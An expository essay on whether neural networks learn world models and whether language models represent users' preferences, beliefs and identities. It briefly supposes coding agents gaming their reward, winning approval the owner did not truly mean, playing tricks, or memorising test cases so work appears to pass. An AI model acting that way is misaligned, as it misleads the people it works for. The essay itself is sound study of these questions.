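
To find out which kind of knowledge the network had, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small set of new examples and tested how it extended them to other cases. A network that already tracked masses, positions and velocities should learn forces easily, since they follow directly from those quantities. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

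They then trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

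A similar test on Othello also gave poor results. Networks further trained to output the board often got discs wrong, but frequently in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They had recovered "enough of" the board for their original training task. Linear probes had read almost the whole board from the original Othello-GPT, so a network may well contain more information than it uses when it learns something new.

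Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit failure to the format of the data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and in its internal map a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. A network without accurate distances can hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

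Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these changes, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of force.

So a general-purpose sequence model can learn something like Newton's law, and the 2025 result doesn't show otherwise. But Liu and colleagues knew the law they were looking for, and they chose the restriction because Newtonian motion depends only on the recent past. Increasing scale helped less than the restriction did. In a simpler task, using fewer bins also helped far more than increasing scale. Doubling the data cut the error in the internal map by slightly more than half, but the gains slowed sharply with very large amounts of data, and wider networks helped little or not at all.

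### A bag of heuristics

The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests why an internal picture might be mostly accurate but wrong in odd places. It reports an attempt to work out how Othello-GPT computes the board, which found many small rules that each cover a few squares. One rule applies when a player takes A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the network's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

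Other parts of the network detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and individual neurons in three of the network's eight layers identified about 75% of them almost perfectly. Switching these neurons off typically changed the probability of the corresponding move much more than the probabilities of other moves, so the network uses them. Some neurons track how many moves have been played, which helps because corners are rarely playable early in the game.

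The post presents the "bag of heuristics" as a best guess and doesn't rule out that the network also uses a more compact procedure. One commenter replied that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. Another pointed out that the network cannot use a finished board from an earlier move to calculate the next one. With only eight layers for up to 60 moves, parallel shortcuts may be close to the best it can do.

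*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) takes the middle position that an approximate match is evidence of a world model that explains part of a system's behaviour. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) support this view. They trained single networks on several Othello-like games with different rules, and found that a probe trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in another almost as well as a probe trained on that game. The shared representation is therefore fairly abstract, and it affects the network's predictions.

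The defenders are right that a rule-like or partial model is still a model, but calling it one doesn't show how often its rules fail with nothing to correct them.

### Attacking chess networks

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such failures directly. They trained 24 chess networks on random, human and computer games. On test games, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Each network then played black against an adversary that chose the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply. The adversary won if the network made a single illegal move.

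The adversary succeeded in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. Against one trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in just under 40%, but those games began with openings from the training data. When games began with ten random moves by each player instead, its success rate rose to 67%, and with 30 random moves each it reached 86%.

These figures are higher than error rates per move would be, because each game gives a network dozens of chances to fail. Unfamiliar positions still have a clear effect without a clever opponent. Against an opponent that played at random, the network trained on human games made an illegal move in 11% of games after familiar openings and in 50% after the longest random openings. Many of the 24 networks also became suddenly unreliable when a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules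 of chess don't change at that point, so those networks must depend partly on the move count.

Balogh and Jelasity found little connection between the board that a probe could read from chess networks and the moves the networks made. In one attack on the network trained on human games, about 81% of its illegal moves were also illegal on the board the probe read, so the network could have avoided them by using that board. However, they probed only the last layer, which leaves little further computation that could use the board. When Karvonen edited the board representation in a similar chess network, its moves did change, so earlier layers may use a board representation that the final step does not.

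### Do data and scale solve the problem?

As defenders can point out, these faults shrink to a large extent as networks get more data and parameters, but in Balogh and Jelasity's experiments more data made failures rarer without removing the positions that cause them. Increasing the number of random training games from 500,000 to 10 million lowered the random opponent's success rate from 95% to 67%, but lowered the targeted adversary's rate only from over 99% to 97%.

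*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) tested the effect of scale on networks that were given the correct position after every move of 10 million human games during training, so they didn't have to discover the board by predicting moves. Across four designs, the largest networks, with around 40 million parameters, reproduced the exact position 99.95% to 99.99% of the time on new human games and 96.6% to 99.0% of the time on random legal games cut to the same lengths. Networks about half the size scored between 92.5% and 98.1% on the random games, so scale considerably narrowed the gap between human and random games.

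On full-length random games, which run longer, the largest networks scored only 61% to 80%. This measure is strict, because one error among 75 items, which include move counters as well as pieces, counts as failure. But scores on human games did not predict the drop, and the ranking also changed, with one design placing second on the shortened random games and last on the full-length ones.

These purpose-built networks are far smaller than current language models, so their error rates are weak evidence of what a leading model would do. But the networks show that rare failures can remain even when the average score improves, and that a researcher has to look for them.

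### Ordinary and unusual choices

Keyon Vafa gave MIT a likely explanation for why networks trained on random data did better in the taxi and Othello experiments. Random players make bad moves that champions avoid, so their games cover the full range of what the rules allow. Training data made up only of shortest routes contains no examples of a driver taking a wrong turn and recovering.

People's writing about what they want is probably more like the shortest routes. The rule "users want their tests to pass" would be right for nearly all the requests a coding agent receives. But suppose the shop owner asks the agent to put a mistake into a copy of the shipping calculator, to check that the tests catch it. The owner now wants a test to fail, and an agent that relies on the rule may fix the mistake it was asked to make.

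To find such failures, a researcher would need to construct unusual requests on purpose. They could also use the same-place test from the taxi study to check whether two differently worded conversations that establish the same wish lead to the same behaviour. A program can generate millions of strange chess positions and check every answer against the rules, but someone has to find out what a person really wants before anyone can mark an agent's answer to an unusual request.

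## Deciding how far the result carries over from boards to preferences

The analogy between boards and preferences assumes that what people want shapes what they write, much as an Othello board shapes the moves. But the moves also determine the board completely, so two people who have watched the same game can't reasonably disagree about the colour of a disc. Choices may not determine preferences in the same way. After watching a friend order lunch for a year, two people can still disagree about what the friend really wants, and watching for another year may not settle it.

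### Why predicting text rewards a model of its author

One reason to expect language models to represent what people want is that wants help determine what people write. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a writer as having beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, which together produce an intention to communicate something, and the writer chooses words to carry out that intention. A language model receives only the words. But most documents are written by one person in one state of mind, so a network that infers this state from the opening lines can better predict the rest. For example, if an author has just argued that root vegetables are sentient, the next paragraph depends more on what else such an author believes than on botany.

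Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles lists ten statements by a single author, and nothing in the text identifies the author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth item correctly identified the kind of author behind a new article 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's initial activations to their average for one kind of author, the network wrote 89% of the time as that kind of author would.

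The probe's score proves little by itself. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, counting how many of the first five statements came from each set would also give the right answer about 98% of the time, and no method could do better. The steering result is better evidence because it shows that the network's representation of the author affects what it writes.

Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment with real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its neurons indicated whether a film review was favourable, and agreed with the reviewer's own rating 92% of the time. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by holding that neuron at one extreme or the other.

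A reviewer who likes a product usually says so within a sentence or two, but most wants are harder to see in text. As Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) note in *On Emergent Social World Models*, text gives less direct information about mental states than about grammar. They tested 48 language models on questions about what characters believe, want or feel, and on questions about what speakers imply without saying it. Models that did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.68). They take this result, together with experiments on the models' internals, as "suggestive evidence" that the models reuse the same machinery for both. Andreas is similarly cautious, describing the representations in the experiments as "narrow slices useful for specific tasks".

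### What a competent agent must contain

A second argument applies to agents regardless of how they were trained. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at achieving a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state with some probability *P*. A world model here is a set of estimates of those probabilities. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach this state, then that one" or "complete either this sequence or that one". A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's probability of achieving any given goal is at least 90% of the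 best possible agent's.

The theorem concerns someone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does, but cannot look inside it. This person can compute an estimate of every *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an event has a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent pursues goals of depth 51, the error is at most 0.10. Raising the depth to 201 lowers this limit to 0.05. If the agent achieves goals only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit at depth 51 rises to 0.14. So even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if the goals are deep enough.

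In the proof, a researcher can estimate how often an action succeeds by offering the agent bets. The agent can aim for either at most *k* successes in the next 50 attempts or more than *k*, and its first move commits it to one. When *k* is 0, "more than *k*" is usually the better bet, and when *k* is 49, "at most *k*" is. As *k* increases, a competent agent has to switch from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" near the number of successes it should expect. If it switches at around 15, the action succeeds about 30% of the time.

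The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of the environment and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must have at least two actions and not randomise. It must also be competent at every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small set of them. Richens and colleagues relaxed this last condition in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

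Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit on the error at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so a perfect agent could treat the event as impossible. The result also excludes agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the model, not that the agent plans with it.

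### When people are part of the environment

Suppose the environment includes the owner of the online shop, who has asked a coding agent to fix a shipping calculator. Some of the probabilities are now about whether the owner will approve a change, ask for an explanation or cancel the job. An agent that reliably achieves long goals that depend on these decisions must contain good estimates of those probabilities. This is a solid reason to expect capable agents to predict people well. *MetaMind* (2026), which proposes world models for groups of interacting agents, goes further, arguing that reliable prediction in such groups requires inferring the others' hidden goals and beliefs. The theorem requires only good estimates, however the agent arrives at them.

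The theorem's assumptions are also harder to meet when the environment includes people. An owner who catches the agent in a trick will check its next change more carefully, so the probabilities of what follows the agent's actions shift. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), other people's behaviour makes the world look unstable to a system that treats that behaviour as noise. A theorist could restore fixed probabilities by counting the owner's memories as part of the state, but the agent could then never return to the state in which the owner had not yet caught it. This breaks the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other.

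A more serious problem is that the agent can't see what the owner wants. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that are partly or even wholly hidden, as long as the failure rate is below one half. This seems to cover mental states, but the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states themselves, so an agent could achieve one without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

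For the coding agent, the owner's satisfaction is a hidden state, and the owner's click on "approve" is an observation. A grader can score only what it observes, so most training rewards the agent for approvals and similar signals. An agent that excels at winning approval must be able to predict it. The extended theorem doesn't show that the agent must also represent satisfaction, which may not match approval when the owner doesn't read the code. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) puts it, a world model need only capture "selected properties relevant to its intended purpose".

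An AI could predict people perfectly and still not know what they want. Richens and colleagues recover an agent's environment from its behaviour and goals, whereas finding out what a person wants requires recovering their goals from their behaviour and environment.

### Why behaviour doesn't determine preferences

Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. They look for a reward function that would explain what a person does. The function assigns a number to each action or outcome to show how much the person wants it. Economists have worked on the same task for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they share a basic difficulty: many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

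Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in a reward function changes neither the person's choices nor their rankings. Other ambiguities matter more. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that an observer can't rule out bonuses that a person gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. Someone who walks to a bakery might value the cake or getting closer to the bakery. Watching the same person in other environments can help, for example after the bakery has moved.

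These results assume that people pursue what they want fairly competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including bad habits, forgetfulness and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

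Take someone who chooses cake over salad 70% of the time. A standard formula for such choices is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*·*d*))

where *p* is the probability of choosing cake and *d* is how much more the person wants cake than salad. The number *b* describes the planner. When *b* is large, the person nearly always takes what they want more. When it is zero they choose at random, and when it is negative they tend to take what they want less. Solving for *p* = 0.7 gives *b*·*d* = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and many pairs of numbers have that product:

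| Rationality, *b* | Preference gap, *d* | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | Slightly prefers cake and is fairly good at choosing it |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | Strongly prefers cake but chooses almost at random |
| −1 | −0.85 | Slightly prefers salad but tends to choose against it |

Observing a thousand more lunches would make the 0.85 more precise but wouldn't separate *b* from *d*. The difference matters to anyone ordering lunch for this person. If the person prefers salad and keeps giving in to cake, the considerate order is salad. If they prefer cake, the strength of the preference still matters when getting cake has a downside. Suppose it requires a walk across town, which the person dislikes by 3 units on the same scale. The trip is worth it if the gap between cake and salad is 8.5, but not if it is 0.85.

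Rawat and Rust give the same formula in a more general form, with a scale parameter that equals 1/*b*. Economists usually interpret it another way, assuming that the person always takes what they want most at that moment and that the 30% of lunches with salad reflect things the observer can't see, such as how hungry the person was. These assumptions rule out a negative *b*, but nothing in the record of lunches supports them.

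How much an observer can learn depends on how much they assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who assumes only that the person is learning to act well and that the person's losses from mistakes become negligible over time. In general, this observer can identify the person's favourite action in each situation but can't tell how the person ranks the other actions. An observer who also assumes that choices follow a formula like the one above can estimate the whole reward function.

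We also don't know what the person believes. They may choose cake because they think it is sugar-free. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, a medical system has learned exactly how well each treatment works. Then some patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two internal models fit everything the system has done so far but favour different treatments for these patients. In other cases, past behaviour does rule out some choices. Their mathematics applies to any agent that maximises something according to a model of the world, so it should apply to people to the extent that they do this.

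### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both.

Some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest available. One is that the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do at every moment, and do it perfectly. A third is that they want the opposite of everything they do and fail every time. Each needs only a description of the person's behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because the planner and reward function that make up any explanation are enough to generate the behaviour.

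Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour can be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite of what we think and their planner pursues the opposite of what they want. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. The reversed explanation is only slightly longer to write down, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

This argument depends partly on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the few operations they rely on, such as reversing a sign, are short in any reasonable language. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias. In one experiment, thinking about an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for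 goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on this conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who predicts a person's every action perfectly may still know nothing about what that person wants. However much behaviour the observer sees, preferring simple explanations need not lead to the truth about those wants. This result doesn't predict what a language model will learn, because nobody trains one by searching for the shortest program. But it does mean that even the best probe may score much lower on wants than on an Othello board, and that sometimes nobody can say what a correct answer would be.

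People constantly infer preferences from behaviour and often do it well. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. The project could assume that people are reasonably good at getting where they want to go. It is much less safe to assume that they are good at getting what they want from their diets, savings or arguments with relatives.

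### Stated aims and shared assumptions

Language models learn from much more than a list of choices, because people also write about their goals and comment constantly on each other's motives. In a novel, a character may eat cake instead of salad and then curse her lack of willpower. A reader won't conclude that she simply likes cake better than salad, and a network that has to predict her next thought shouldn't represent her that way either.

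Armstrong and Mindermann support this reply. Their result applies to human observers too, so they ask how people can agree about each other's wants. They answer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People can't have derived these assumptions from watching behaviour alone. But the assumptions show up everywhere in writing, so a network trained to predict that writing can learn to imitate the judgements they lead to.

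This doesn't refute the theorem, because speaking and writing are also behaviour, and there is always a planner under which a person says the opposite of what they want. To dismiss that possibility, an observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. A language model can learn that people make this assumption about each other. The assumption is enough for most purposes, since almost any reader would correctly conclude that the shop owner wants a calculator that charges the right price.

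But a network trained this way learns the common interpretation of people's behaviour, including its mistakes. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, with a large dataset of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people actually make. However, the models' inferences about people from their choices correlated highly with those of human observers. The models had apparently learned how people think other people decide, and people overestimate each other's rationality too.

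Newer models may have corrected some of this. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models on questions that economists use to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, while the most advanced ones often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. But these are the models' own answers, and a model can answer like a person without being able to predict what a person would answer.

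The same problem arises with ordinary facts. Andreas describes a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a neutral prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully, and larger models were more likely to be wrong than smaller ones. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the share of truthful answers rose to 58%, and when the prompt contained conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. So the model could produce better answers than its default ones. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers, but for questions about human motives, the common opinion is often all they have to check against.

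Sometimes people don't even share an opinion. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A network trained on text from all these people can learn that they disagree, but it can't work out from their disagreement who is right.

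Combining people's preferences raises a further problem. Suppose Ana prefers cake to salad and salad to fruit, Ben prefers salad to fruit and fruit to cake, and Cleo prefers fruit to cake and cake to salad. Then two of the three prefer cake to salad, two prefer salad to fruit, and two prefer fruit to cake. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a loop like this to show that sometimes no single scoring of the options can fit the combined preferences. In the formula from the cake example, with *b* = 1, each two-thirds majority implies a gap of 0.69 between two scores. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any loop of scores must add up to zero. A network can avoid the contradiction by representing Ana, Ben and Cleo separately, much as Andreas's network kept the encyclopedia's authors apart, but it then has no model of what the three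 want as a group.

### Saying, choosing and endorsing

How well the evidence from boards carries over depends on what "wanting" means. The person who chooses cake 70% of the time may say that they want to eat less sugar. After weighing their health against their enjoyment of dessert, they might stand by that aim or decide it was too strict. A model could correctly predict what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would endorse on reflection, and be wrong about the other two.

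The analogy with boards is closest for what people say they want. These statements appear in the training data, they help to predict the text around them, and researchers can check a model's prediction by asking the person. The answer may depend on who asks and how they phrase the question, but a model can learn those patterns too. Evidence that a network represents what writers are trying to say could fairly directly support the claim that it represents what people say they want.

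Researchers can also check predictions about people's choices by waiting to see what people do. The theorem about competent agents applies most directly here, since an agent whose goals depend on people's decisions needs to predict those decisions. But as the cake example shows, predicting choices isn't the same as knowing the preferences behind them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly says that a reward function that developers fit to people's comparisons of a model's answers can produce a useful system, but that without further assumptions it doesn't measure how well off people are. Accurate predictions of choices in familiar situations are therefore evidence about preferences only where there is independent reason to think people choose well.

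What people would endorse on reflection is much harder to check. People write about regrets, arguments and changes of mind, and a model could learn from this text what someone would probably say after thinking a matter over. A researcher could record the model's prediction, give people a week to read and discuss the question, and then compare their answers with the prediction. This would test predictions about only one way of reflecting, and the same people might reach different conclusions after a week with different readings. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Every square in Othello has a correct label, but if a person's considered view depends on how they reach it, there may be no single answer for a network's representation to match. New questions are harder still, because nobody has yet written down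 the arguments that would persuade people. The success of probes on boards and maps gives little reason to think that a model already contains the answers.

For many everyday requests, these distinctions make no difference. If the shop owner saw a working calculator next to one that had only memorised three test orders, they would say they wanted the working one, choose it, and still be glad a year later. An AI that modelled what they say, what they choose, or what they are later glad of would therefore write the same code. The distinctions matter when a person asks for help with something they may regret, such as taking out another loan or sending an angry letter to a sister.

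## Testing whether a model represents users, their beliefs and their intentions

It is much easier to test whether a model represents some facts about a user than others. A user's age stays the same throughout a conversation, so a researcher can label it once. A belief can be out of date, so the researcher has to know what the person has and hasn't seen. An intention can change from one message to the next, and often only the user can confirm it. The evidence that language models represent age, beliefs and intentions gets weaker in roughly that order.

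### Who the user is

Estimating who is writing can help a chatbot, just as estimating the players' skill could help the chess network. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for estimates of users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-Chat, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta. Real conversations labelled with these attributes were hard to find, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write about 13,900 conversations, with instructions to make each one reflect the user's assigned attribute.

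The researchers added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation and trained linear probes on the model's activations at the last word. On new conversations, the probes picked the right category 94% to 98% of the time.

The researchers trained another set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. These were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%, but worked better for steering the chatbot's answers. For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions and had the chatbot answer each one twice, with its activations pushed towards opposite categories, such as adolescent and older adult. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the categories, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. GPT-4 succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 80% to 93% when the researchers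 steered with the more accurate probes.

In one case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers steered its estimate of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights. The steering changed what the chatbot presented as fact, as well as its tone. But strong steering can also bring a topic such as poverty into an answer, and GPT-4 would count that as a success too.

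The reading scores are much weaker evidence. Garg trained a classifier on short runs of letters or words from the same conversations, without using the chatbot's activations, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time. Every reading probe scored within this classifier's margin of error. The user's messages alone were enough to reach that accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute.

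Chen and colleagues had pointed out that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which suggested that the probes weren't simply detecting features of the text. But the probes used only a single position, so their accuracy would also rise with depth if later layers merely collected verbal clues there from the rest of the conversation. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out a model of the user. A better test would use conversations from one source for training and another for testing. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which leaves some room for a probe to do better.

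### A picture built on stereotypes

A model can also use a wrong picture of the user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, replaced role-play with templates so they could vary one cue at a time. In each of 14,000 conversations, a simulated user introduced themselves and then asked for advice six times. Only some users stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. Their questions mentioned either neutral things, such as bread, or things that people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup.

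The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained their probes only on the introductions and included a "no information" category. When users hadn't stated their race but mentioned stereotypically Asian things, the probe on Gemma classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when they mentioned only neutral things. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

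Asking the models directly would not have exposed this. When a user asked "What is my race?", or a similar question about another attribute, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases. But when a user asked Llama, after one such conversation, for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Even after users stated their gender, the probe on Llama got it wrong up to 38.6% of the time for some users. When users' interests clashed with stereotypes about their stated gender, Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

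In neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards classifying the user as a child, although nobody had mentioned age. A probe trained on single sentences may misread a long conversation. However, the researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to each group's name, and this measure too showed the influence of stereotypes.

Steering a model towards the user's stated identity mostly corrected the error. Steering it towards "no information" did not reliably stop it from guessing, and often made the stereotyped group appear in even more of the indirect answers.

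### What a person believes

To test whether a model represents someone's belief, a researcher needs a case in which the belief is false. Psychologists have long used the false-belief task for this. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The person being tested is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. Someone who tracks only the marble's location will say the box. To give the right answer, the basket, they must also take into account that Sally didn't see Anne move it.

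Language models have a mixed record on such stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant wrote 40 new stories, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In another experiment, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the character would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent.

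*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy also depended strongly on details of wording, such as whether the question used the verb "thinks". OLMo 2 13B learned to follow what happened in a story before it learned to follow what a character believed, and was generally better at the first.

The worst failures come from stories that researchers selected because models get them wrong. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that on one such set, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. It adds that adults sometimes fail on altered versions too. Researchers can find such failures, but these scores don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

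### Reading and changing beliefs

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for beliefs inside Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each version is followed by a statement, either that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

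The researchers could read the truth from many of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Their accuracy in reading Noor's view was no better than chance for most heads, but it was above 80% for a group in the middle layers.

This result is more impressive than the 98% for age. Let *w* be +1 when the statement is true and −1 when it is false, and let *s* be +1 when Noor saw the swap and −1 when she didn't. Noor agrees with the statement when *w* × *s* = +1. As with the black and white discs in Othello, a linear probe can't compute this product from *w* and *s*, so the network must already have combined them. Counting words wouldn't help the probe either, because each statement follows both versions of the story.

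The steering results are harder to interpret. Without steering, Mistral answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true and 33% when it was false. Steering it along the direction for "true for the character, false in reality" doubled accuracy on false beliefs to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85%. Steering along a random direction had almost no effect.

On harder questions, where the model had to infer a belief from what a character did, the same method raised accuracy on false beliefs from 22% to 44% but lowered it on true beliefs from 91% to 61%, so average accuracy fell. The steering evidently affects how the model answers questions about beliefs, but part of the effect may be that the model answers more often that people are mistaken, whether or not they are.

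### How a model looks up a belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the process in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B. Its stories involve two characters and two containers. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

As the model processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it also stores the marks of the character and container that go with it, both "second" in this case. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model looks for a drink stored with matching marks and identifies the second drink. A later step retrieves the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these last two steps a lookback.

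To test this account, they copied activations into this story from another with different drinks and the characters in the opposite order. The right answer there was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so those layers hold the word itself. Copying them from between layers 34 and 52 changed "coffee" to "beer".

Beer was the wrong answer to both questions, but it was the first drink in the original story. The copied activations must therefore have contained something like "the first drink" instead of the name of a drink. This is strong evidence because the researchers had predicted this odd result.

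If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla is doing, the model uses another lookback to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows. The main experiments used 80 examples each, all from simple template stories that the model had answered correctly, so they are better evidence of how the model succeeds on such stories than of why it fails on others.

### Machinery that isn't only for minds

Tracking a belief this way may not require anything specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues compared false-belief stories with stories about photographs, which can also be out of date, as when a photograph shows a full shelf that someone has since emptied. They also used short Python snippets in which one variable either keeps a copy of an old list or changes along with the original.

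In Qwen2.5-14B, attention heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether a belief, photograph or copy differed from the current state of affairs. Later heads retrieved the answer. Individual heads had similar effects across the belief, photograph and copy tasks, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90 for the heads that detect a difference.

The researchers then steered the model on belief stories using directions taken from the other tasks. The photograph direction changed the answers slightly more than the belief direction, and the code direction had about three-quarters of the belief direction's effect. Other transfers between tasks were weaker. On code, for example, the belief direction had only 36% of the code direction's effect.

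A model can pass a false-belief test using a mechanism that detects when a record is out of date. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also contains a mechanism specific to beliefs. Detecting outdated records is still useful, since an assistant needs to know when its user hasn't seen the latest version of a file. But passing the test is weak evidence that the model also understands what the user hopes or intends.

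Tsvilodub and colleagues asked a related question about pragmatic reasoning, or working out what a speaker implies. In each of 20 models, they found the units whose responses differed most between stories about mental states and similar stories without them. They then switched off these units, at most 1% of each model's total, and compared the effect with switching off the same number of units that had barely responded.

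Switching off the mental-state units reduced accuracy on both mental-state and pragmatic tasks. The losses were 0.25 and 0.30 on the study's statistical scale, only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than in the comparison. Accuracy on general language tests did not clearly fall, but the researchers couldn't show that accuracy fell more on pragmatic tasks than on those tests.

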